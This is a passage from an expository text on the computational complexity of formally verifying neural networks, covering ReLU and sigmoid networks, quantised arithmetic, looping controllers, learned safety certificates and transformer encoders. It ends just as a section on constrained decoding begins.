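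If the new weights must come from a finite grid, such as the numbers the hardware can store, repair belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because one can guess the weights and then solve an ordinary verification problem. If the weights may take any real value, repair belongs to ∃∀ℝ, which is like ∃ℝ but allows a "for all" after the "there is". Wurm conjectures that each version is complete for its class. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a result that places existential-universal sentences about real numbers in the counting hierarchy, a nested series of classes within PSPACE built from majority questions like those in PP.

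Repair tools usually search over real numbers and then round the result, which can undo the repair. Suppose two successive connections read the same stored weight w, so that the network turns an input of 1 into w², and the rule requires an output between 1.99 and 2.01. A weight of 1.414 satisfies the rule. But if the hardware stores only two decimal places, no weight does, because 1.41 gives 1.988, 1.42 gives 2.016, and negative weights give the same squares. Developers should therefore verify the network again after rounding, which is an ordinary verification query and easier in the worst case than searching for the repair.

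### Sigmoid units and the exponential function

Products of unknowns can also appear when all the weights are fixed. Many networks use smooth activations instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid

σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1),

which rises from 0 to 1, or the similar function tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. No finite list of linear conditions describes such a unit exactly, so a list of on-off states no longer works as a certificate. For some networks of this kind, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide reachability exactly.

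In 1951, Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, if the statement is written with addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. He asked whether an algorithm could still do this if the statements also contained the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that this open problem is equivalent to exact verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, which computes ln(max(0, x) + 1).

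An algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify these networks, because y = σ(x) means the same as (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, and the other units have similar translations. For the opposite direction, Isac and colleagues had to build the logarithm from the four units. If x lies between 0 and 1, then

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, or ln 0.5. The query only has to require that some number a satisfies σ(a) = x, which makes a equal to σ⁻¹(x), so the network doesn't need to compute the inverse functions. Logarithms also give products, since for positive numbers ln u + ln v = ln w means that u · v = w.

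Tarski's problem allows any number of quantifier alternations, while a verification query contains only "there is". The two are equivalent by a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, who showed that it is enough to decide statements about the bounded function e^(1/(1+x²)), and that a program can rewrite each of these statements using only "there is". For ReLU networks, each alternation seems to make verification one level harder. For these smooth networks, an algorithm for the simplest reachability questions would also give one for rules with any number of alternations, though perhaps a very slow one.

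Macintyre and Wilkie also proved in 1996 that Tarski's algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture holds for the real numbers. The difficulty is recognising when two expressions are exactly equal. Computing them to more and more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but expressions that agree to a million digits may still differ later. Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexpected equalities. It concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if every multiple is zero. If it is true, then among these numbers and their exponentials there are at least n that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. For example, no such equation would connect e and eᵉ.

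In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof by showing that, if the conjecture holds, every true statement about real exponentiation follows from a natural list of axioms. A program could then decide any such statement by searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time. The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) assumed it for the main theorem of *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

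The equivalence depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, an algorithm for Tarski's problem would be sufficient for exact verification but is not known to be necessary, so exact verification may be possible even if no such algorithm exists. Ivanov and colleagues had already found an exact verification algorithm for sigmoid-type networks with a single hidden layer.

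### A tolerance with a gap

Engineers can avoid the exponential function problem by giving up exact answers near the boundary of the forbidden region. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, a paper mainly about networks that run in a loop, define a suitable tolerance. Linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden region, and the engineer chooses a positive rational number δ. The verifier then has to answer as follows:

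- "Yes" if some allowed input leads to an output at distance δ or less from the forbidden region.
- "No" if every allowed input leads to an output more than 2δ from the forbidden region.
- Either answer if neither of these conditions holds.

Suppose the bank forbids scores of 100 or more and sets δ to 0.5. The verifier must answer "yes" if any score reaches 99.5 and "no" if all scores stay below 99. If the highest score is 99.2, either answer is acceptable. If the bank rejects every network that gets a "yes", it never approves one that can reach 100, so the method is sound for the original rule. It isn't complete, because the bank may reject the network whose highest score is 99.2.

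With this tolerance, a rounded input can serve as a certificate. A program computes the network's output with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts the certificate if the result is within 1.5δ of the forbidden region. In a "yes" case, some input gives a computed output within 1.25δ of the region. In a "no" case, every computed output is more than 1.75δ away. If a single distance separated the "yes" and "no" cases, an output exactly at that distance could require the exact comparison that makes Tarski's problem difficult.

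Bournez and colleagues prove that, with the tolerance, the problem is NP-complete even for networks with at most six units per layer. Their theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, but not softmax or transformer attention layers. Their hardness proof starts from ReLU networks with four units per layer and imitates each step with smooth units, using four to carry the current values forward and two to approximate the ReLU. Isac and colleagues had already cited a similar result for networks of any width.

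Halving δ requires only about one more binary digit of precision, so a small δ adds little to the work of checking a certificate. An engineer can therefore choose δ far below any difference that matters in practice. Finding a certificate may still take exponential time, as it may for ReLU networks.

With the same kind of tolerance, checking for weight faults is again in NP, provided the inputs and weights are bounded. A certificate can then list the faulty weights and the input, with enough digits that rounding changes the output by less than δ/4. The number of digits needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The earlier example had no finite exact certificate, but x = 0.7071 and y = 1.4142 satisfy both of its equations to within 0.00002.

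### Quantised networks and bit-vector rules

So far the networks have computed with exact numbers, but a computer rounds each result to a limited number of bits. A quantised network stores its weights and values in a small, fixed number of bits. Eight bits, with four after the binary point, can represent the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. If a unit adds 5 and 4, the sum is too large for this format. Depending on the hardware, the result is capped at 7.9375 or wraps round to −7, which a ReLU then turns into 0. A verifier that uses the exact sum, 9, is therefore checking a different network from the one that runs.

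Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, compare two languages for rules about quantised networks. Linear rules are lists of linear equations and inequalities that must all hold. Bit-vector rules apply "and", "or" and "not" to the individual bits of a number. In the eight-bit format, a bit-vector rule can require the last four bits to be 0, so that the output is a whole number. A linear rule can't express this, because if it allows 2 and 3 it also allows every value in between.

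The complexity also depends on how the input specifies the number format. If the network is already quantised, its stored weights have the full width of the format, so a wider format makes the input longer. The input can instead give the weights as ordinary fractions and add an instruction such as "use 1,000,000 bits". The number in that instruction has only seven digits, but a single value in the format takes up a million bits.

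| Arithmetic | Linear rules | Bit-vector rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | Not applicable |
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Format given as input, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given as input, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given as input, any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

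The complexity of verification increases from NP to PSPACE only when bit-vector rules are combined with a short description of a very wide format. Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness in 2021, and their result can give the impression that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the richer specification language, but their own table shows that this is only part of the explanation. Bit-vector rules remain NP-complete for networks that are already quantised, and linear rules remain NP-complete even when the format is part of the input.

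This conclusion depends on the assumption, made in the proof for linear rules, that a program can quantise the network in polynomial time. The assumption is reasonable for a weight such as 3/8, which needs only three binary digits after the point. But 1/3 has infinitely many binary digits, so just writing it out in a million-bit format takes about a million steps, which is exponential in the length of the instruction. Without the assumption, the proof doesn't show that linear rules stay in NP, and a wide format alone might make them harder too.

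The network's arithmetic also contributes to the increase. Without a network, deciding whether any numbers satisfy a bit-vector rule of this kind is NP-complete, even for a very wide format. The rule's operations treat each bit position separately, but addition in the network carries information from one position to the next, so a long number can record the steps of a long computation.

These carries also explain why fixed-point arithmetic needs no more than PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues' program checks an input and output from the last bit to the first, as one adds two numbers on paper. At each position, it only has to store the carries, the on-off states of the units, some information about rounding and its current position. This takes a modest amount of memory, however wide the format is. In floating-point arithmetic, the program must align numbers with different exponents before adding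 them, which may require storing a huge number of bits. If the exponent has a constant width, the shift is bounded and the method still works. Whether PSPACE is enough for every floating-point format remains open.

The distinction between NP and PSPACE matters little for current hardware. Number formats for neural networks rarely exceed 64 bits, and with such a limit a complete input is short enough to serve as a certificate. An engineer can therefore use bit-vector rules to check the network that actually runs, and the problem stays in NP.

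## A controller that runs in a loop

A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output helps determine the next input. A cruise-control network reads the gap to the car in front and the speed at which the gap is closing, and outputs an acceleration. The acceleration changes both, and the network reads them again a tenth of a second later. The natural rule is that the system never reaches an unsafe state, which here is a gap of zero. Checking each output on its own isn't enough, because one that looks reasonable may still lead to a crash many steps later.

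### How the limit on steps affects the complexity

Bournez and colleagues study a simple version in which one ReLU network computes the next state of the whole system from the current one, so it stands for the controller and the car together. The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and no layer has more than four units. Linear inequalities describe the possible starting states and the unsafe region. The complexity of deciding whether the loop can reach the unsafe region depends on how many steps it may take:

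| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Written in unary, with one stroke per step | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The way the limit is written matters because it changes the length of the input, as the description of the number format did for quantised networks. In unary, a limit of a million steps takes a million strokes, so a program that goes through every step does work proportional to the length of the input. In binary, the same limit takes 20 digits, so the same work is exponential in the length of the input. Binary is the better model for a rule such as "no crash in ten years", because at ten decisions per second the limit is about three billion steps, which takes only 32 binary digits to write.

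If the limit on steps is written in unary, one can chain together one copy of the network per step and treat the result as a single feedforward network. A list of which units are on in every copy is then a short certificate, as it is for a network that runs once. If the limit is written in binary, this list can be exponentially long, which puts the problem in NEXP. If the starting state is known exactly, no certificate is needed, because running the loop gives the answer in exponential time. Without a limit, a program can check one step, then two, then three. It will eventually find a path to the unsafe region if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever.

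Restricting the network's width therefore doesn't make these problems tractable. Verification takes polynomial time with one unit per layer, and the case of two units per layer is open.

### A Turing machine in four numbers

The hardness proofs turn a Turing machine into a network. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step, the machine reads one symbol, may overwrite it, changes its internal state and moves the head one place. Bournez and colleagues store the part of the tape to the left of the head in the first of the four numbers, store the machine's state and the rest of the tape in the second, and use the third as scratch space.

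To store a tape in one number, they use the same base-4 digits as in the counting results for narrow networks, here with 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. The symbols 101 become the digits 3, 1, 3, which gives

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

The rest of the tape adds further digits, but these add at most 1/64. A few ReLU units can read the first digit of such a number x:

first digit = 1 + 8·max(0, x − ½) − 8·max(0, x − ¾).

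For 0.859375 this is 1 + 2.875 − 0.875 = 3. The network then computes 4x − 3 = 0.4375, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the remaining symbols, 01. To write a symbol, it adds the new digit to the number and divides the sum by 4.

Ordinary binary fails for two reasons. The tapes 0111… and 1000… would both become the number ½, so the network couldn't tell them apart. The first binary digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, but the output of a ReLU network can't jump. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The formula above rises gradually from 1 to 3 in the gap between ½ and ¾.

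But the starting region is a box, and almost none of the numbers in it are codes. For example, ⅛ is 0.02 in base 4, which is not a code. On such inputs the simulation could do anything, including reaching the unsafe region for reasons unrelated to the machine. The network can't first convert every input to a valid code, because it computes a continuous function. There is a gap between any two codes, so a continuous function that outputs only codes would have to send the whole box to a single one.

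The fourth unit solves this problem by recording errors. Before each step, the network computes a value that is 0 if the machine's state is valid and the digits about to be read are 1 or 3, and positive otherwise. The fourth unit stores the largest of these values so far. For ⅛, it rises to ½ at the first step and never falls. The unsafe region includes only states in which this unit is 0, so the loop can reach it only by simulating the machine correctly on some tape. Invalid digits that the head never reaches don't affect the simulation. The loop can therefore reach the unsafe region exactly when some tape makes the machine accept, and no algorithm can decide this in general without a limit on the number of steps.

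The construction needs exact arithmetic. Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies the number and any error in it by 4, so after 20 such steps an error has grown about a trillionfold. If the whole loop ran on a chip with 32-bit numbers, its four values would have at most 2¹²⁸ combinations, so an algorithm could in principle follow every path until it repeats, but this would take far too long.

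### One step instead of all of them

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every loop, but a particular loop may still have a short safety proof. The usual proof uses an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the loop never leaves. To show that the loop stays in the set, and therefore stays safe forever, a verifier has to check only that every single step from a state in the set ends inside it.

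Every safe loop has an invariant, since the set of states it can reach is an invariant. But this set may have no description that a program could use. If every safe loop had a certificate that one fixed program could check, an algorithm could decide whether a loop is safe by searching for a certificate and for a path to the unsafe region at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed. Since the problem is undecidable, some safe loops have no such certificate.

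*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses invariants in a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a control envelope, a set of rules that define the allowed actions in each state, usually more than one. An engineer first proves the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. VerSAILLE then derives a condition on a single run of the network, and a verifier checks that the network stays within the envelope in every state of the invariant. If it does, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the loop for unlimited time.

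### Cruise control

In the paper's cruise-control example, the car in front drives at constant speed. The controller makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds and can brake at a rate of up to 100. Suppose the gap between the cars is p and closes at speed v. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by v²/200 before it stops closing, so the invariant requires v²/200 to be at most p. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration within the car's limits only if full braking that starts 0.1 seconds later would still prevent a crash.

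If the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25, the braking distance is 3.125, so the state is in the invariant. Holding that speed for 0.1 seconds reduces the gap to 2.5, which is too short to stop in. Braking fully for the same time leaves a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 15, which needs a braking distance of 1.125. From the starting state, the envelope allows any braking rate above about 22.

The condition contains v², which standard verifiers for linear rules can't handle. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N3V, approximates each curve with straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. Because the approximation can produce false alarms, N3V checks each suspected violation against the original condition. It does this separately in each region where the network is linear, which keeps the exact check small.

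The tool took 47 to 300 seconds per network, depending on the network and the precision of the approximation. It found that a network with 256 ReLU units chose unsafe actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs. One of these mistakes, at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, led to a crash. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting some practice runs in the unsafe regions the tool had found. After two rounds, N3V proved the network safe for unlimited time except at gaps below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake can take over. This proof took 124 seconds with the coarsest approximation.

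Tools that follow the loop step by step did much worse on this example. For each step, they compute a set that contains every state the car could be in afterwards. This set is always slightly too large, so the errors build up. Of the four tools that Teuber and colleagues tried, only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, and only for 0.009 per cent of the states that N3V had covered.

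They also used an envelope from earlier work to check networks with 270 units that tell pilots how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For an intruder in level flight, N3V proved two of the eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each, leaving aside the advisory "clear of conflict". It found unsafe advice from the other six and took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network to list all the regions where this happens. In one case, a network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

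A third example shows why simulation can't replace verification. A network that steered an airship around obstacles didn't crash in 30,000 simulated steps, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions caused problems only after particular sequences of gusts, which the simulation's random wind almost never produced.

### What the envelope costs

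To use VerSAILLE, someone must supply the envelope and prove it safe. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the underlying model describes the real system. The cruise-control proof does not cover braking by the car in front.

The method can also reject a safe controller. Suppose the gap always starts above 50 and the network keeps it there. The network's output at a gap of 5 doesn't matter, but the verifier still checks that state because it belongs to the invariant. An engineer could exclude such states by proving a smaller invariant, which takes more work and may depend on the particular network.

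In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) worked out an invariant by hand for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Before each dose, the current concentration plus the highest concentration that the new dose alone can cause must not exceed the limit. If each dose peaks before the next one is due, what remains of earlier doses only decreases, so the total stays within the limit however many doses the patient receives.

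The peak is proportional to the dose, so for a given patient the condition is linear in the network's output and a standard verifier can check it. Sirman and colleagues proved in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the condition implies safety for unlimited time. Rocq takes the verifier's result as an axiom, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the proof. The condition also sets no minimum dose, so a network that gives hardly any vancomycin satisfies it but leaves the infection untreated.

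### Learned certificates

Researchers have also trained neural networks to find invariants. A barrier certificate is a function that gives each state a number, below a threshold for starting states and above it for unsafe ones, such that no step leads from below the threshold to above it. The states below the threshold then form an invariant. A Lyapunov function proves the stronger property that the system approaches a target, such as a pendulum's upright position. The function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step.

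Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The controller first learns to imitate a classical one, because training both from scratch often fails. During training, a gradient search looks for states in which the function doesn't decrease and adds them to the training data. A verifier then divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the function's change in each box. If all the bounds are negative, the proof succeeds. Otherwise, training continues with the new counterexamples.

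The verifier checks the function itself, so it doesn't matter how training found it. But the check leaves out a small zone around the target, where the decrease becomes too small to verify numerically. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the system settles exactly at the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the method only on a pendulum and a path-tracking system.

Such proofs have been hard to extend to systems with many variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports regions of guaranteed stability 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, but the largest system it verified had six variables.

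The largest result comes from Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour's *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026). They took 787 seconds and 13,666 simulator queries to produce a controller and a barrier certificate for a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables. For a model of traffic on 1,000 stretches of road, they took 542 seconds to certify that no stretch ever exceeds a density of 40 if all start at 5 or less. They also tried two earlier methods on a population model with three variables, and neither finished within 12 hours.

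Alavi and colleagues' method applies to monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or the input never lowers any part of the next state. The unsafe region must also be closed upwards, so raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate that is itself monotone. Simulating the highest corner of a box of states is then enough to bound the next state for the whole box, however many variables there are.

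Monotonicity also makes the problem much easier, so the achievement is smaller than the number of variables suggests. In the oscillator network, a controller that always chooses the lowest input is at least as safe as any other. In the traffic model, every other run is bounded by the one that starts with the fullest roads and always has the highest inflow. Many controllers violate the condition, including ordinary cruise control, because a smaller gap makes the controller brake harder, which lowers the closing speed at the next step. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the systems in their experiments were already monotone.

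Another helpful restriction is contraction, which means that any two runs of the system get closer together over time. The Turing-machine construction needs differences to grow, and multiplies them by 4 whenever it reads a digit. Bournez and colleagues believe but haven't proved that loops which never increase distances avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains controllers together with a proof that the loop contracts. It checks the proof by computing bounds instead of searching exhaustively for counterexamples, because exact methods are hard to scale to deeper networks and systems with many variables.

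## Checking a transformer on every input text

A text can have any number of words, just as a controller's loop can run for any number of steps. Suppose the bank uses a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to accept or reject written payment orders. The bank might require the transformer to accept only orders in which an amount directly follows every "pay". To check this, a verifier must decide whether the transformer accepts any text that breaks the rule.

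*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a simpler question, whether a transformer accepts any text at all. A verifier for rules like the bank's could also answer this, because a transformer accepts nothing exactly when it satisfies a rule that forbids accepting any text. If the simpler question is undecidable for some kind of transformer, then checking richer rules is undecidable for that kind too. The paper covers encoders, which read a whole text and accept or reject it instead of writing an answer.

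### Attention, positions and precision

An encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention then passes information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a score for every position in the text, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. Real transformers use softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Theorists often instead study hardmax, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. For scores of 2, 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, while hardmax gives ½, ½ and 0. After each round of attention, a small feedforward network processes every position separately. The verdict depends on the final vector at the last position.

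An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so an encoder needs another way to represent word order. It usually uses a positional encoding, which adds numbers that depend on the token's position. These numbers may repeat after a fixed period or keep growing. The results below also depend on precision, the number of bits the encoder uses for each value.

### A text that describes a tiling

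Sälzer and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable for encoders that use hardmax and fairly expressive attention scores. In these encoders, the positional encoding contains the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, and a small ReLU network may process each score before hardmax.

The proof encodes a tiling problem. There are finitely many types of tile, with two lists of which types may stand side by side and which may stand one above the other. The tiles fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The problem is to decide whether some triangle, of any size, obeys both lists, starts with one given tile and ends with another. No algorithm can decide this, because a tiling can record a Turing machine's computation. Each row holds the machine's tape one step after the row above, and the lists allow the final tile only if the machine halts.

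Writing the rows one after another turns a triangle into a text, with one token per tile. The encoder's first two layers compute each token's row and column from the positional encoding. Tiles side by side in a row are neighbours in the text. If a row has r tiles, the tile below each one is r positions further on. For example, the second tile of the third row is token 5, and the tile below it is token 8.

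An attention head in the third layer finds this tile by giving its position the highest score. If the target is position t, multiplying two vectors can give t − j for each position j, and the ReLU network turns this into −|t − j|. The score is 0 at the target and negative everywhere else, so hardmax selects only the target. Two more heads find the previous and next tokens, and the feedforward network compares the tiles with the lists. The fourth layer collects the results at the last token. The encoder therefore accepts some text exactly when a valid tiling exists.

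The problem remains undecidable even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For example, in a text of a million tokens, the largest sum in the positional encoding is about 500 billion, which fits in 39 bits.

### Counting with softmax

That proof left open whether softmax makes the problem easier. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that it doesn't, even for encoders with two attention layers and no positional encoding. These encoders ignore word order and only count. When all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight, so the attention head computes a plain average.

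In a text of ten tokens with three a's and four b's, the first layer averages a value that is 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.3. ReLU units then keep the 0.3 at each b and replace it with 0 elsewhere. The second layer's average is 4 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.12, which is the product of the two counts, 3 × 4, divided by 10². By multiplying counts this way, the encoder can test whether the counts in a text solve a polynomial equation. The counts in each text serve as whole-number values for the unknowns, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether such an equation has a whole-number solution. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of equations that multiply at most two unknowns at a time.

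It also matters where an encoder rounds its numbers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no program can decide whether a two-layer transformer accepts at least one text if the transformer rounds to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. So no program can compute, from such a transformer's size, the length up to which a tester must try texts before concluding that it accepts none. If one could, trying every text up to that length would decide the question. If the transformer also rounds inside attention, such a length can be computed, but it is exponential. With p bits, some single-layer transformers accept only texts with at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a.

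### Finite precision and a finite context window

A deployed model uses a fixed number of bits and reads texts only up to a maximum length, its context window. Either restriction makes the question decidable.

| Encoder | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|
| Hardmax, expressive scores, exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers, no positional encoding | Undecidable |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, periodic positional encoding | In NEXP |
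| Fixed-width arithmetic, any positional encoding | Decidable, NEXP-hard |
| Each head picks a single position, with masking | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Expressive scores, length limit written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Expressive scores, length limit written in unary | NP-complete |

An encoder with fixed-width arithmetic can't keep track of everything in a very long text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, for instance, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to 0 once n is large enough. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange used such limits to show that one can cut certain stretches out of a long enough text without changing whether the encoder accepts it, provided that their length is a multiple of the positional encoding's period. So if an encoder accepts any text at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and this text can serve as a certificate.

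Masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions or only to later ones, can make the problem harder still. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that, for masked encoders whose heads each pick a single position, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, which contains NEXP.

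Their proof also uses tilings, but each tile in the text now comes with its column number in binary, as in 0000a#0001b#0010c#. One head finds the previous "#" and checks that the number has gone up by one. Another finds the most recent tile with the same column number, which is the neighbouring tile in the previous row. A fairly small encoder can therefore check rows of 2ⁿ tiles, and successive rows can represent successive binary numbers. With n = 10, a row has 1,024 tiles, so the count can run to 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ rows, before the encoder accepts. The result depends on how heads break ties for the highest score. If they attend only to earlier positions and pick the earliest tied position instead of the latest, the problem is in NEXP.

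The unary result suits a context window, since whoever runs the model has to process every token anyway. An accepted text is then a short certificate, so the question is in NP, like reachability for a ReLU network. Being in NP doesn't make the search feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, there are about 10^469,897 full-length texts, so an algorithm that tries them all would be correct in principle but could never finish in practice.

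### Graph neural networks

Attention connects every position to every other, but a graph neural network passes information only between neighbours, such as friends on a social network. In each layer, every account combines its own numbers with the sum of its friends' numbers. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) uses the example of a network that detects bots. One rule is that any account sending at least 100 messages a minute must get a bot score of at least 0.6. To check this rule, a verifier has to consider every possible arrangement of friends, friends of friends and so on.

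A counterexample can be very large. With four friends per account and ten layers in the network, about a million accounts at the outer edge can affect the score. But the verifier can work through this tree one branch at a time and reuse the memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Checking quantised feedforward networks against linear rules is in NP, so the unknown graph adds to the difficulty. The problem still seems easier than checking masked transformers, probably because attention can link any two parts of a text, so a verifier can't treat them as separate branches.

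### What verifiers have certified

Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers "remain largely out of reach" of the tools that verify feedforward networks. Existing transformer verifiers check much narrower properties, typically whether small changes to one given sentence can alter its classification.

Even this is difficult, because an attention score multiplies two unknowns, the query from the position that collects information and the key from the position it collects from. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that finding the largest output of a single head is NP-hard with only two tokens, if each number in their vectors may vary within an interval. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range.

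If each word may only be replaced by one from a list, such as its synonyms, the worst case for one head is easy to find. Let token j have score sⱼ and value hⱼ. The head's output is then

Σ e^(sⱼ) hⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ),

which exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. Once the query word is fixed, each term of this sum depends on a single word, so a program can choose the best replacement for every word separately. It then repeats this for each candidate query word. With 20 words and five candidates for each, there are 95 trillion possible texts but only about 500 scores to compute.

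This shortcut does not work for a whole transformer, because after the first layer each vector depends on many words and the choices are no longer separate. Ataei developed a method that computes upper bounds for vectors that vary continuously, and tested it on each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately. The bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from linear bound propagation, the standard method.

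Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, verified complete encoders. Their tool, BuFFeT, improves the linear bounds on products. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q · k is at most q and also at most k. The smaller of the two is the better bound, but it isn't linear, and following both through every layer would take exponential time. BuFFeT instead uses a mixture,

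(1 − α) · q + α · k,

which is linear and correct for every α from 0 to 1. The more precise of its two versions searches for the best α for each product.

The researchers tested encoders with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four, all of which classify reviews as positive or negative. In each of 1,400 tasks, the tool looked for the largest distance one word's vector could move without changing the classification. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier method. With six, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large, but on one dataset the average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

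A certified distance is useful against word substitutions only if the vectors of real synonyms lie within it. It also guarantees only that the model's classification stays the same, whether or not it is correct, and the models misclassified 17 to 19 per cent of the unaltered sentences in that dataset.

Developers can also train a model to be easier to certify. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) penalises sharp changes in a model's output and gradient during training. This raised certified robust accuracy by up to 23.4 per cent over earlier methods. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test texts that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under word substitutions.

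Some rules can be checked on texts of every length by checking a small program instead of a trained network. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use examples to learn programs written in C-RASP, a language that describes what transformers can compute by counting. One such program accepts a text if its brackets are balanced. A model checker then tries to prove properties of the program. Proving such properties is undecidable in general, but learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark. A proof about the program applies to a trained transformer only if the two agree on every text. Checking that agreement also means reasoning about all texts, and for the encoders that Bergsträßer and colleagues studied, deciding whether two of them always agree is EXPSPACE-complete.

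### How far this is from "never gives dangerous advice"

Suppose the bank wants a chatbot that never gives dangerous advice, such as telling a customer to move their savings to a stranger's account. BuFFeT can show that a review is still classified as positive when the vector of one word moves slightly. But the bank's rule would have to cover every conversation, and the chatbot writes answers rather than classifying text. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) that transformers which write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. Without a limit on length, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a model will ever give a particular answer.

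The bank would also need a precise definition of dangerous advice. Software can enforce a rule about an answer's form while the model writes, but whether advice is dangerous depends on what it means and who receives it. The bank could train a second model to label answers as dangerous or harmless, and require that no conversation lead to an answer it labels dangerous. A verifier would then have to check whether any conversation leads to that label. This is the same problem as checking whether a transformer accepts any text, but it involves two large models. Even if the verifier proved that no conversation leads to that label, the chatbot could still give dangerous advice that the second model labels as harmless.

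## Grammar rules on generated text

Making a language model write only valid commands takes far less work than proving that it will never write an invalid one, because the proof has to cover every possible text. Suppose the bank uses a language model to process invoices, and a payment program carries out whatever command the model writes. The command must be "hold", or "pay" followed by one of two approved accounts, A7 and C3. The software that draws each token from the model's probabilities can enforce this rule without access to the model's weights, a technique called constrained decoding.

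### One token at a time

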